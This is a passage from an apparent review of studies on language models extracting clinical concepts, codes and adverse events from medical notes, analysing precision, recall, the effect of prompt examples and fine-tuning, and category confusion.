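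A model with a high F1 can also produce many false labels if the notes contain many entities. In Hu and colleagues' study, the 50 test notes from UT Physicians contain about 130 entities each. If Llama-3-70B's precision on these notes was about equal to its F1 of 0.93, it marked about nine entities per note that did not match the reference. Some of those will have been the right phrase with a word too many or too few, which is scored as an error but hardly matters to a doctor.

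Accuracy, like F1, does not show which kind of error a model makes more often. In the seizure study, Llama's 74% accuracy does not show whether the model more often wrongly reported seizures or wrongly reported freedom from seizures. The second error could lead a researcher to count a failed treatment as a success.

The choice of test documents can hide false positives. *Prompt, Plan, Extract* excluded five of its original 58 test reports because the annotators had found nothing in them to label. Any value a model extracts from such a report is a false positive, so excluding these reports may have lowered the false positive count, and cannot have raised it, for both the trained system and the prompted ones. Most notes in a hospital's full archive don't mention any particular rare finding, so a model searching the archive for one would mostly read documents like these.

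## Eleven models prompted, shown examples and fine-tuned on the same notes

Most of the comparisons so far set a prompted model against a different model trained for the task, so they can't separate the effect of training from the difference between the models. Frydman-Gani and colleagues tested the same eleven general-purpose models on the same psychiatric notes in three ways: with instructions only, with a few examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on the task. With instructions only, all eleven assigned labels too often. Adding examples reduced this problem in most of the models but made it much worse in one. Fine-tuning removed most of the false positives, although several models then missed more than they had when prompted.

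### One question per concept

The notes are in Spanish and come from Clínica San Juan de Dios, a psychiatric hospital in Manizales, Colombia. Each "document" is one section of a note, such as the chief complaint. Two clinicians marked 136 concepts, from depressed mood and suicidal ideation to technical terms such as circumstantiality, which means reaching the point only after long detours. The scores cover the 109 concepts with at least three instances in both the training and the test documents.

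A random sample of test documents could have missed the rarest concepts, so the team chose the 358 documents step by step until they held at least a fifth of the marked instances of each eligible concept. The team had also favoured the parts of the record richest in symptoms. The concepts are therefore probably more common in the test than in the hospital's notes as a whole, where they are rarer and precision would be lower.

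Each prompt gave a model one document and one concept, and the model answered yes or no. Each model answered 39,022 of these questions without examples and the same number with them. A few lines about a patient can mention only a fraction of the 109 concepts, so the right answer is usually no, and even a slight bias towards yes will produce many false positives. Agrawal and colleagues saw something similar when they asked InstructGPT separately for discontinued drugs and got active ones. Because a model doesn't see its other answers, it can also answer yes to guilt, hopelessness and depressed mood based on one sentence about sadness.

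Llama3-70B took 81 seconds to answer one question about each of 100 documents on a machine with four graphics processors. At that speed, checking a million documents for 109 concepts, with one question per concept, would take about 2.8 years.

### Over-assignment with instructions only

The table shows five of the eleven models. Each figure is an average over the 109 concepts.

| Model | Zero-shot precision | Zero-shot recall | Few-shot precision | Few-shot recall | Fine-tuned precision | Fine-tuned recall |
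|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-8B | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-nemo | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-small | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

When given only instructions, all eleven models had higher recall than precision. Aya-8B, a small multilingual model from the company Cohere, had the highest recall, 0.89, but its precision was 0.13, so on an average concept about seven of every eight yes answers were false positives. High recall means little by itself, because a program that answered yes to every question would have a recall of 1. Mistral-small had the highest precision, but more than four in ten of its yes answers were still false positives.

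A fairly low rate of wrong answers can cause this. For a concept that appears in 5% of documents, Mistral-small's averages imply that it wrongly answers yes for only about 3% of the documents without the concept. The same calculation for Aya-8B gives about 31%.

The averages also hide large differences between concepts. Mistral-small had an F1 of at least 0.8 on 25 concepts and 0.6 or below on 57. A hospital interested in one of those 25 might find prompting good enough, but it would need labelled notes to find out which concepts they are.

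Larger models were not consistently better. In the Qwen2.5 family, recall rose with size, from 0.64 for the 7B model to 0.82 for the 14B and 0.86 for the 32B, while precision fell from 0.56 to 0.49 and 0.44. The larger Llama 3 model had higher precision and recall than the smaller one, but its macro-F1 of 0.53 was no higher than that of Qwen2.5-7B, which is a tenth of its size.

Misread negations probably explain few of these false positives. The scoring ignored assertion status, so a model should not have lost points for overlooking "denies" or "ten years ago". Presumably the models more often inferred a concept the text did not mention, or applied one to a phrase that the clinicians had marked as something else.

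### What the examples changed

In the second test, the prompt included up to five examples per concept, all of them phrases that the clinicians had marked as that concept. None showed a passage for which the right answer was no. The examples were the same for every model and document.

With examples, recall rose in ten of the eleven models and precision rose in eight. Mistral-small improved on both and had the best macro-F1 with examples, 0.74, up from 0.60 without them. Low energy, psychomotor delay, poor insight and hyperverbosity (talking too much) gained the most on average, each by about 0.4 in F1. Clinicians can express all four in many ways, so a few local phrases probably help a model more with them than with a concept like cocaine use.

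Adding examples mainly led other models to label more concepts as present. Llama3-70B's recall rose from 0.82 to 0.94 while its precision stayed at about 0.45. Aya-8B's recall reached 0.98 with a precision of 0.12. Mistral-nemo changed the most. Its recall rose from 0.53 to 0.88, but its precision fell from 0.49 to 0.26 and its macro-F1 from 0.46 to 0.37. For a concept present in 20 documents, Mistral-nemo's averages correspond to roughly 11 true positives and 11 false positives without examples, and 18 true positives and 50 false positives with them.

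### Why positive examples may push a model towards yes

Examples that are all positive may affect a model in two ways. They show how the clinicians at this hospital express a concept, which should raise both precision and recall. The answer is also yes in every example, which should raise recall and lower precision. Mistral-small's results look like the effect of the wording, Mistral-nemo's like the effect of the repeated yeses, and Llama3-70B's like a mixture of the two. Frydman-Gani and colleagues did not try prompts that included negative examples, so their results can't confirm this interpretation. Neither effect explains why Mistral-7B had higher precision but lower recall once it was given examples.

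Experiments outside medicine support the idea that the balance of examples matters. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama-3.1-8B judge whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. The model judged the same answers each time, and only the four examples in the prompt changed. When three of the four were labelled yes, the model accepted 86% of the answers on one dataset, where human annotators accepted 56.5%, and 83% on another, where annotators accepted 63.5%. When three of the four were labelled no, its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the annotators' rate.

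Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model is already slightly biased towards answering yes, so examples answered yes add to the bias and examples answered no only cancel it. The high zero-shot recall of most of the psychiatric models is consistent with this. Mistral-nemo fits the explanation less well, since it had the lowest zero-shot recall of the eleven. The evidence for the one-sided effect is also thin, because it comes from a single set of mostly yes examples, and that set had a different mix of question types from the others.

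*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested prompts in which all the examples have the same label, as they did in the psychiatric prompts. Six small models without instruction tuning were given eight descriptions all labelled "cat" and then asked to classify descriptions of dogs. Their accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Liu also tested two instruction-tuned models using the chat format. The gap between balanced and uniform examples shrank to 18 points in one and reversed in the other. The psychiatric study used instruction-tuned models, so any effect of uniform examples there was probably partial and different in each model.

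*BiasICL* (2025) also found that models reading medical images predicted a malignancy or a collapsed lung more often as the share of positive examples rose, with two exceptions among the chest X-rays when every example was positive. A model's initial leaning matters too, since *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards yes and others towards no.

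The closest clinical contrast is a study of German urology notes by Lenz, Ustjanzew and colleagues (2025), *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation*. They asked eleven open models whether a passage contained a tumour diagnosis. Without examples, most models over-reported diagnoses, although the prompt told them to be cautious. Adding examples raised specificity in almost every model and barely changed sensitivity in those with at least seven billion parameters, including Mistral-nemo. The examples were half positive and half negative to avoid pushing the models towards yes, and the negatives included passages that mentioned a tumour as suspected or ruled out.

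The two studies differ too much to settle the question. Lenz and colleagues asked about one broad concept, which was present in 75% of their 149 passages from only 25 patients. Still, a hospital that writes a yes-or-no prompt can add a few negative examples with little effort, and near misses are probably the most useful. It could also use examples to improve detection and then filter the results in a separate step, as in the form-filling system in *sebis at CRF Filling 2026* (2026).

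### What fine-tuning changed

Frydman-Gani and colleagues then trained every model on 1,477 labelled documents from the same hospital. Each training item paired a document with the full list of concepts in it and the phrase that supported each one. Unlike five positive phrases, these items include what the clinicians left unmarked as well as what they marked.

Fine-tuning raised average precision to between 0.88 and 0.90 in every model except Mistral-7B, which reached 0.81. Aya-8B rose from 0.13 to 0.88. Fine-tuning lowered recall in five of the eleven models compared with instructions alone, and in nine compared with examples. Llama3-70B's recall fell the most, from 0.94 with examples to 0.74. After fine-tuning, all eleven models had higher precision than recall, the reverse of the pattern with instructions alone. A team that wants a model to flag every possible case for a person to check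 might therefore prefer the prompted Llama3-70B, despite its false positives.

The models' macro-F1 scores also moved closer together, from a range of 0.20 to 0.60 with instructions only to a range of 0.75 to 0.86. Aya-35B, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-small, the smallest of the three, shared the top score. Llama3-70B, the largest model in the study, reached only 0.79.

Some of the gain in precision may come from the change in format rather than from training. The fine-tuned models read each document once and wrote a list of concepts, so they could leave a concept out without answering a question about it. No model wrote such a list from a prompt alone, and no fine-tuned model answered the yes-or-no questions, so the study can't separate the two effects. The fine-tuned models also sometimes listed things that weren't target concepts, such as classes of drugs. The scoring excluded these, which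 is reasonable because a simple filter would remove them, but the precision figures therefore don't count everything the models added.

Concepts with more training examples generally had higher scores, but consistent wording could make up for having few. Hypothymia, a technical term for low mood, was rare in the training notes, but every fine-tuned model had an F1 of at least 0.89 on it because the clinicians' annotations for it hardly varied. The fine-tuned models repeatedly missed poor response to psychotropic medications, a broader concept that doctors describe in many ways.

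### An older system and a second hospital

The team had already used the same training notes to develop a simpler system that searches for fixed patterns of words. *Leveraging Natural Language Processing for Psychiatric Phenotyping from Spanish Electronic Health Records* (2025) describes it as light and interpretable. It covers the 88 concepts that were frequent enough and on which the annotators agreed well enough, and its macro-F1 on them was 0.85. On these concepts it did significantly better than all eleven prompted models, with or without examples. After fine-tuning, at least six of the models scored higher than the pattern system, and only Llama3-70B was significantly worse.

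For a hospital that already has labelled notes, word patterns are a serious alternative to fine-tuning a language model, and they run on far cheaper equipment. However, they can miss wording that nobody anticipated. Fine-tuned models did better on altered memory and change in weight, and they detected panic and psychomotor agitation, for which there were no patterns. The patterns did better on cocaine and on TECAR, a Spanish abbreviation for electroconvulsive therapy under anaesthesia. Fine-tuning made the language models worse at finding TECAR, even though the training notes contained both spellings used in the test.

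Frydman-Gani and colleagues report that 100 concepts had an F1 above 0.8 with either the patterns or at least one fine-tuned model. That count is somewhat optimistic, because it is based on each concept's best score among twelve systems on the same test documents, and some concepts occur only a few times in those documents.

The team also used the patterns to build a model that it could share. Hospitals are reluctant to release models trained on real notes because the models may reveal parts of them. The team therefore had Llama3-70B write artificial notes around short phrases taken from the annotations, and trained Mistral-small on them. The artificial notes often mentioned further symptoms that had no label, and the model trained on them had a macro-F1 of only 0.49. After the pattern-based system labelled the extra mentions, raising the number of labels from 3,440 to 5,427, training on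 the notes gave a macro-F1 of 0.79 and a precision of 0.82. Fine-tuning a model on other incompletely labelled notes would probably cause a similar loss.

The team also tested the fine-tuned models on 309 documents that the same clinicians had labelled from the Hospital Mental de Antioquia, a larger public psychiatric hospital. On the 97 concepts with enough instances at both hospitals, macro-F1 fell for every model. It fell least for Mixtral-8x7B, from 0.83 to 0.81, and most for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.81 to 0.65. Larger models generally had smaller drops.

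Most of the loss at the new hospital was in recall. Qwen2.5-7B's recall fell from 0.76 to 0.58 and its precision from 0.89 to 0.82, and no model's precision fell by more than 0.07. The over-assignment did not return. The pattern-based system had an F1 of 0.77 when its developers moved it between the same two hospitals, though on a different selection of concepts. Both hospitals are Colombian and psychiatric, so the test is weak evidence of how the models would perform on notes from a general hospital or another country.

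### How far the scores apply

The zero-shot scores come from old models. The newest of the eleven, Mistral-small, dates from January 2025, and a preprint, *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Phenotype Extraction from Electronic Health Records* (2025), had already reported the same main scores that August. The team also needed models it could run on its own secure computers, so it tested no proprietary models. A current model may over-assign much less on the same notes.

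The models ran with each weight compressed to 4 bits so that they would fit on the available graphics processors. Compression can lower accuracy, and Frydman-Gani and colleagues suspect that the loss is greater for Spanish and for psychiatric terms than for everyday English. They did not run uncompressed versions for comparison. Less than 10% of Llama 3's original training text was in languages other than English, so prompted models may also do better on English notes.

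The reference labels ignore assertion status, so a precision of 0.90 for suicidal ideation would mean only that nine in ten flagged documents mention it. Many of those may say that the patient denies it. The team also trained the models to mark cues such as negation, family history and uncertainty, but did not score them on this. A hospital that wants a list of patients with current symptoms would need to use those cues, and errors in marking them would add to the false positives counted here.

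## Confusing one clinical category with another

The prompted psychiatric models only had to decide whether a concept was present. Many uses of clinical text also require classifying what a passage describes, for example whether an instruction concerns a blood test or a scan. General-purpose models are better at detecting relevant passages than at classifying them. Marking absent concepts as present mainly lowers precision, but putting a passage in the wrong category also lowers recall, because the error counts as a false positive for one category and a miss for another.

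### Follow-up actions in discharge notes

When a patient leaves hospital, the family doctor has to find the few sentences in a long discharge note that call for action. *CLIP* (Mullenbach, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset for training models to find them. Four physicians and a resident labelled 718 discharge notes of intensive care patients from MIMIC-III, marking every sentence that requires action after discharge and sorting the actions into seven categories. In the training notes, 28.6% of the labelled sentences belong to more than one category. Wu and colleagues later included the dataset as a task in BRIDGE.

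*Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction* (Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan, 2026) tested five models on the 100 test notes without fine-tuning. The notes contain 15,591 sentences, of which 1,771 (11.36%) have at least one label. Each prompt contained 15 consecutive sentences, and the model had to label all of them.

The researchers' initial prompt listed the categories and asked for one directly. After studying the errors, they added definitions and examples, then split the task in two to stop the models from labelling sentences that merely describe the patient's stay. The first prompt asks only whether a sentence calls for action. An instruction to hold aspirin for two weeks does, but "Discharged on atorvastatin" does not, because nothing changes, and neither does advice to follow up as needed. Sentences that pass go to the second prompt,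 which defines the seven categories, gives positive and negative examples, and allows more than one answer. If a model wrongly drops a sentence at the first stage, that sentence never gets a category.

On the first question, GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) had a precision of 0.844 and a recall of 0.785. That works out to about 260 sentences wrongly flagged and 380 missed across the 100 notes. Unlike the prompted psychiatric models, GPT-5.2 missed more sentences than it wrongly flagged.

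A BERT model fine-tuned for the task finds sentences that need action better than GPT-5.2 does, with an F1 of 0.866 to 0.813, the measure both studies report. Two of the CLIP physicians, compared with each other on 13 notes, reached 0.930. Dalmia and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 beat BERT at this stage by 0.895 to 0.668, but those two numbers measure different things. The 0.895 is an average over two classes, sentences that need action and sentences that don't. The second class makes up almost nine tenths of the text and is easy to get right. GPT-5.2's precision and recall imply an F1 of about 0.98 on it, which raises the average well above 0.813. The 0.668 is BERT's average over all seven categories in the harder second stage.

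Mullenbach and colleagues adapted BERT extensively to the task. They trained it further on 250,000 unlabelled sentences from the same hospital's discharge notes, fine-tuned it on 518 labelled notes, and included two sentences of context on either side of each sentence it classified. They also adjusted the cut-off for each label to get the best F1 on a separate set of notes, whereas a prompted model has no comparable setting to adjust.

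### Seven categories instead of two

At the second stage, GPT-5.2 had the highest macro-F1 of the five prompted models, at 0.570, compared with 0.668 for BERT. The table also includes MedGemma-27B, Google's medically tuned model.

| Category | Share of training sentences | BERT F1 | GPT-5.2 F1 | GPT-5.2 precision | GPT-5.2 recall | MedGemma precision | MedGemma recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
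| Patient instructions | 6.55% | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Appointments | 4.59% | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Medication | 1.88% | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Laboratory tests | 0.69% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Procedures | 0.28% | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Imaging | 0.18% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
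| Other | 0.05% | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The fall from 0.813 to 0.570 overstates how much GPT-5.2's performance drops when it has to sort sentences into categories, because macro-F1 gives the tiny "Other" category as much weight as appointments. If the test notes have the same mix of categories as the training notes, GPT-5.2's micro-F1 would be about 0.72, compared with BERT's 0.81. Sorting would then lower GPT-5.2's score by about nine points and BERT's by about six. The rare categories also contain very few sentences, perhaps 28 for imaging and 44 for procedures, so small differences in their scores mean little.

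In five of the seven categories, GPT-5.2's precision and recall are within three points of each other. Mistaking one category for another would produce this pattern, but so would equal numbers of unrelated false positives and misses. Dalmia and colleagues do not report how often the models mistook each category for each of the others.

Medication has by far the largest gap, probably in part because definitions differ. Dalmia and colleagues define the category as instructions to start, stop, change, hold or adjust a drug. Mullenbach and colleagues told their annotators to leave out drugs simply added to the patient's list and mark only those likely to need the family doctor's attention, such as antibiotics with an end date or a drug that the patient must pause and restart. A model following the broader definition would label some new prescriptions that the annotators did not mark.

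Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, found 67% of the medication actions with a precision of 0.48, so it missed far fewer than GPT-5.2 and was slightly more precise. Laboratory tests were the only category in which any of the prompted models beat BERT. Gemini-3-Flash had a precision of 0.885 on them and an F1 of 0.754, just above BERT's 0.745.

MedGemma did badly at both stages. On the first question, its precision was 0.379 and its recall 0.582, and it falsely flagged about 17 sentences per note, compared with fewer than three for GPT-5.2. For imaging, it assigned about four wrong labels for every correct one. Dalmia and colleagues suspect that its medical tuning left it with too little training in structured output. If so, it would share this weakness with several of the medical models in BRIDGE.

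### The instruction to stop Lasix

Some of the false positives at the second stage look like good answers. One discharge note contains the line "STOPPED: Lasix, please stop taking this medication". The models labeled it as both patient instructions, because it addresses the patient, and medication, because it stops a drug. The reference labels for sentences like this often include only patient instructions. The medication label then counts as a false positive at the second stage, even though the same answer is correct at the first, which tests only whether the sentence calls for action.

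Dalmia and colleagues blame the missing medication label on a rule based on section headers, but as Mullenbach and colleagues describe it, the rule only adds the patient-instructions label and never removes another. The CLIP annotators were originally supposed to mark only instructions specific to the patient and skip general advice, such as calling the doctor in case of fever. They found that line hard to draw, so Mullenbach and colleagues had a program apply the patient-instructions label to every sentence under the headings "Discharge instructions" and "Followup instructions". The annotators must therefore have left out the medication label themselves. They may have overlooked it or thought that a drug stopped for good needs no follow-up, since the published guidelines mention pausing and restarting a drug but not ending it.

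The header rule is more likely to cause misses. The prompt calls the category "case-specific instructions for patient", which is close to the definition the annotators abandoned. A model that applies the name literally will skip general advice that the program labelled. Cutting the notes into blocks of 15 sentences makes this worse, because the heading may fall in one block and the instructions under it in the next.

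Dalmia and colleagues give a second example, from a note whose discharge list contains two antibiotics with medication labels and several drugs without them, including aspirin and oxycodone. That fits the CLIP guidelines, since a course of antibiotics ends and someone has to check that the patient finishes it. But the annotators also labelled an earlier sentence, in the account of the hospital stay, about stopping ampicillin and continuing the other two antibiotics, and did not label a similar sentence about continuing aspirin. Dalmia and colleagues consider the ampicillin label a mistake because the sentence describes the past. The annotators may instead have reasoned that the patient was still taking the two antibiotics at discharge.

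A model can also take the past tense too literally. One note records that doctors started a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, with a target range for a clotting test. A doctor would understand that the patient needs continued blood tests, but the models often dropped the sentence at the first stage because it states no instruction.

Dalmia and colleagues did not count how many of the errors are really mistakes in the reference. Missing reference labels lower a model's precision, but they can't explain the whole gap on medication, because GPT-5.2 also failed to find 61% of the medication labels that the annotators did assign.

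### One lung disease out of seven

Interstitial lung disease is a group of disorders that inflame or scar the lungs. Doctors often can't be sure which one a patient has, so their notes may list several candidates. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2026) describes a test of twelve models on the latest note of each of 100 patients at Stanford's specialist clinic. The models answered ten yes-or-no questions about each note, such as whether the patient had the disease at all, or had ever been hospitalized with breathing problems. Each question came with written rules, which a specialist had refined on ten other patients' notes until GPT-4o got every answer right.

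On these questions, the best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was right 97.5% of the time, while three specialists averaged 96.2%. The specialists had an advantage because the correct answers were the consensus they reached afterwards. Seven of the twelve models did not differ significantly from the specialists. The weakest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was 70.2% accurate. It assigned labels far too often, with a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.54.

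The Stanford team then asked gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b which of seven types of lung disease each patient had. The larger model's accuracy fell to 91.1%, from 97.5% on the yes-or-no questions, and the smaller model's fell to 88.0%, from 97.0%.

Part of the increase may be due to the prompt, which the team adapted from the yes-or-no version without refining it further. The models also often answered with a ranked list, as a doctor might, such as "unclassifiable" followed by two named diseases. The score therefore depends on the team's rule for these lists, which counted any answer containing "unclassifiable" as that category and otherwise took the first disease listed.

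Choosing among seven types also answers more than a single yes-or-no question does. If a model answered a separate question for each type with 97.5% accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would get all seven right for only 84% of patients. The 91.1% therefore doesn't mean that a registry would do better by asking about each type separately, though a registry that records the type of disease should expect more errors than one that records only whether the patient has it.

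Yes-or-no questions can also be hard. In the Stanford test, accuracy was only 80% to 90% on whether symptoms had got worse, because notes often described more coughing in one section and a stable patient in another. Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, asked 46 models about 29 conditions, one at a time, in 380 notes. The best F1 was 0.725, from Llama 3.3 70B, with a precision of 0.70. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Some of the conditions were broad groups, such as "other neurologic disorders", so the models still had to decide what belonged in them. The Stanford prompts listed the diagnoses, scan findings and drugs that counted as a yes, which probably explains some of the difference in results.

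### From a diagnosis to its code

A model has many more categories to choose from when it assigns a diagnosis code. *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding* (Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues, 2025) tested five chatbots on sections from 300 hospital discharge summaries. The chatbots were given no examples and asked for the main diagnosis and its codes in ICD-9, the predecessor of ICD-10. Between 79% and 90% of the diagnoses matched the one in the record. The models got the codes right for far fewer patients, from 14.6% for Gemini-1.5 to 45.3% for OpenAI's o3.

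The two percentages come from tests of different strictness. A code had to match the recorded one, but a diagnosis counted as correct if a language model trained on scientific text rated it similar enough in meaning to the recorded diagnosis, so a near miss could pass. The F1 scores for codes were lower still, between 0.024 and 0.122. The reference appears to include every code in the patient's record, but the models gave codes only for the main diagnosis, so they would have missed many codes even if they had coded that diagnosis perfectly.

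The study's clearest evidence of category confusion is that "General symptoms" was among the ten most frequent groups of codes from ChatGPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Gemini-1.5, but not among the top ten in the hospital's own coding. Human coders normally leave out a symptom when they have coded the disease that explains it. However, the prompts left out the recorded diagnosis and gave the models the patient's complaints, history and test results, so the task was closer to making a diagnosis than to extracting one. When the cause of a complaint was unclear, a model may have had little to code except the symptom.

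### Why more and closer categories cause more errors

One closely related category can cause far more errors than many unrelated ones. In a hypothetical example, a model wrongly chooses each of ten unrelated categories once in a thousand cases, which together makes about 1% of its answers wrong. If it also wrongly chooses one closely related category once in five cases, that category alone makes 20% of its answers wrong.

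Larger medical catalogues usually have more similar categories, because people mostly extend a catalogue by splitting its categories. The American version of ICD-10 has about 72,000 codes that a hospital can bill for, and many differ in a single detail. For example, Yuan, Shing and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* that a model may give I11.0, hypertensive heart disease with heart failure, instead of I11.9, the same disease without heart failure. On 120 outpatient notes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 43.0 out of 100 for exact codes. The score rose to 53.8 when they also accepted codes that matched up to two levels higher in the catalogue, so near misses account for almost a fifth of the points the model lost. Most of its errors were further from the right code.

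Broad categories remain easier than exact codes even for a fine-tuned model. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), a Llama 3-70B model fine-tuned on artificial notes reached an F1 of 0.864 for the broad ICD-10 category and 0.704 for the exact code, compared with 0.180 for the exact code without fine-tuning. Scores based on only the first three characters of a code, such as the 0.87 for gpt-oss-120b in *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models*, are therefore not comparable with scores for complete codes.

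More categories also make each one rarer, which lowers precision because rare categories can pick up stray passages from common ones. In the discharge notes, patient instructions are about 36 times as common as imaging. If a model found all of the roughly 28 imaging sentences in the test notes, but also put 1% of the roughly 1,000 patient instructions under imaging, its precision for imaging would be only 0.74. Putting 1% of the imaging sentences under patient instructions would barely change its precision for patient instructions.

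Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, tested the same models on the 50 most common codes in MIMIC-III and on its full set of codes. On the full set, the precision of Qwen3-4B, a small general model given no examples, fell from 52.7% to 24.2%, and its micro-F1 fell from 10.0 to 3.0. The best trained encoder's micro-F1 fell only from 68.1 to 59.7, but its macro-F1, which weights all codes equally, fell from 63.5 to 28.3, so rare codes are hard for trained models too.

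The boundary between two close categories is often a local convention that a general model has had no chance to learn. Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026) make this argument about text classification outside medicine in *From Confusion to Clarity*. They identified the pairs of labels a model confused and added written rules for telling them apart, which raised macro-F1 by up to 10 points. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026), reducing the number of labels from six to two improved accuracy, and removing the label "Offensive" helped most. This suggests that overlap in meaning caused more of the errors than the number of labels did.

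Medical conventions can be just as arbitrary. del Moral-González, Gómez-Adorno and Ramos-Flores (2025), in *Comparative analysis of generative LLMs for labeling entities in clinical notes*, asked versions of Llama 2 and Mistral to list the diseases, symptoms and procedures in 90 case reports. In one report, Mixtral, the largest Mistral model in the test, listed an excess of one type of white blood cell as a disease, while the reference lists it as a symptom. Mixtral listed fever as both. In texts about rare diseases, general models have also confused signs, which a doctor observes, with symptoms, which a patient reports.

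The scores in that test appear to show that the models found the right terms but put them in the wrong categories. Among models that could produce the requested format, precision was usually above 0.93 when the category didn't count and mostly between 0.4 and 0.5 when it did. But the higher figure is close to meaningless, because the team calculated it by looking for each reference term in the model's output, so invented terms could hardly lower it. A fine-tuned encoder, BioBERT, had a precision of only 0.54 on the same categories, so the labels were hard to reproduce even after training. These models date from 2023 and are now of historical interest.

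A long list of labels doesn't always lead to poor results. In *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records*, which covers circumstances such as housing and work, the best F1 was 0.89 for broad domains and 0.88 for their subcategories, though the two scores came from different OpenAI models. Training can help. In *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026), a test outside medicine, a fine-tuned generative model lost almost no accuracy as the list grew to 112 topics, while a model that judged each topic separately lost more than a third of its macro-F1.

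*Decoding Complications* (Asperger, Weller and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest clinical counterexample. It tested ten models on sorting 1,000 short free-text entries from a German stroke registry under 89 labels. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 0.889, with a precision of 0.953 and a recall of 0.833, so it omitted correct labels more often than it added wrong ones. MedGemma 27B reached an F1 of 0.644. The models were better at recognising complications than clinical findings or pre-existing illnesses. The annotator could see GPT-5.2's labels while working, which probably raised the scores.

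The labels also suited the task unusually well. Asperger and colleagues had a language model generate them from the registry's entries, merged or removed ambiguous labels, and had a senior neurologist review the list before finalizing it. A hospital that designs its own categories can do the same, but one that has to report ICD-10 codes must use categories defined by others.

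## Adverse events across whole patient records

Asperger and colleagues' stroke registry entries were short, and the models sorted them one at a time. Drug safety researchers usually need a single answer for each patient, drawn from a whole record that can run to hundreds of notes. Every extra note gives a model another chance to produce a false positive. The model also has to judge whether the drug caused an event, not just whether the event happened. Both problems lowered precision in the *irAE-GPT* study by Bejan and colleagues, published in April 2026.

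### Three models and 442 patients

Immune checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that release a brake on the immune system, which may then attack healthy organs such as the bowel, liver, lungs, skin or hormone glands. Bejan and colleagues looked for these side effects with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, giving the models only instructions. The records came from two hospitals and seven trials run by the drug company Roche. The scores below pool all the yes-or-no decisions about individual side effects.

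| Source | Patients | Notes per patient | How the team chose the patients | Positive notes needed | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | 100 | 264 | At random from 747 treated patients | 6, 10 or 18 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| San Francisco | 70 | 7 | Admitted to hospital for a side effect | 1 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Roche trials | 272 | 1 | Broad search for possible side effects | 1 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.41 |

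Nearly six in ten of the labels were false positives at all three sources, although the sources differ greatly. The Vanderbilt notes include every type of document, and 42 of the 100 patients had no side effect. The Roche reports are single narratives that doctors and scientists wrote to describe adverse events in standard terms.

Precision would probably have been lower if the prompts had included a complete list of side effects. Each site's prompt listed only those that its annotators had recorded at least once, so the models had no chance to falsely report any others.

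GPT-4o had the best F1 scores overall. *AI finds drug safety signals in clinical notes* (VUMC News, 2026), Vanderbilt's own account of the study, gives them as 56%, 66% and 62% for the three sources. These scores are for side effects grouped by organ system. For individual side effects at Vanderbilt, the three models scored between 46% and 48%. According to the same article, a model might qualify for automated clinical decision support at 80%, and the lead researcher, Cosmin Bejan, says the performance falls short of what that use requires.

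### The counts behind a high specificity

The team also labelled 667 individual notes from 20 Vanderbilt patients for 17 side effects. They published precision, recall and specificity for each side effect, which are enough to work out the counts. For fever, GPT-4o had a recall of 0.667 and a precision of 0.080. This fits three notes with a true fever label, two of which the model found, and 23 false positives. Those counts give a specificity of 641/664, or 0.965, which matches the published figure. Six fever notes, four of them found, and 46 false positives would give the same precision and recall but a specificity of 0.930.

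The same method gives these counts for GPT-4o:

| Side effect | Notes with it | Found | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myasthenia gravis (a muscle-weakening disease) | 47 | 46 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Colitis | 27 | 21 | 7 | 0.75 |
| Hypothyroidism | 47 | 44 | 20 | 0.69 |
| Neuropathy | 51 | 15 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Rash | 34 | 27 | 43 | 0.39 |
| Pneumonitis | 8 | 6 | 13 | 0.32 |
| Hypophysitis (inflamed pituitary gland) | 12 | 11 | 35 | 0.24 |
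| Fever | 3 | 2 | 23 | 0.08 |
| Muscle pain | 3 | 2 | 39 | 0.05 |
| Joint pain | 3 | 3 | 64 | 0.04 |
| All 17 side effects | 354 | 282 | 352 | 0.44 |

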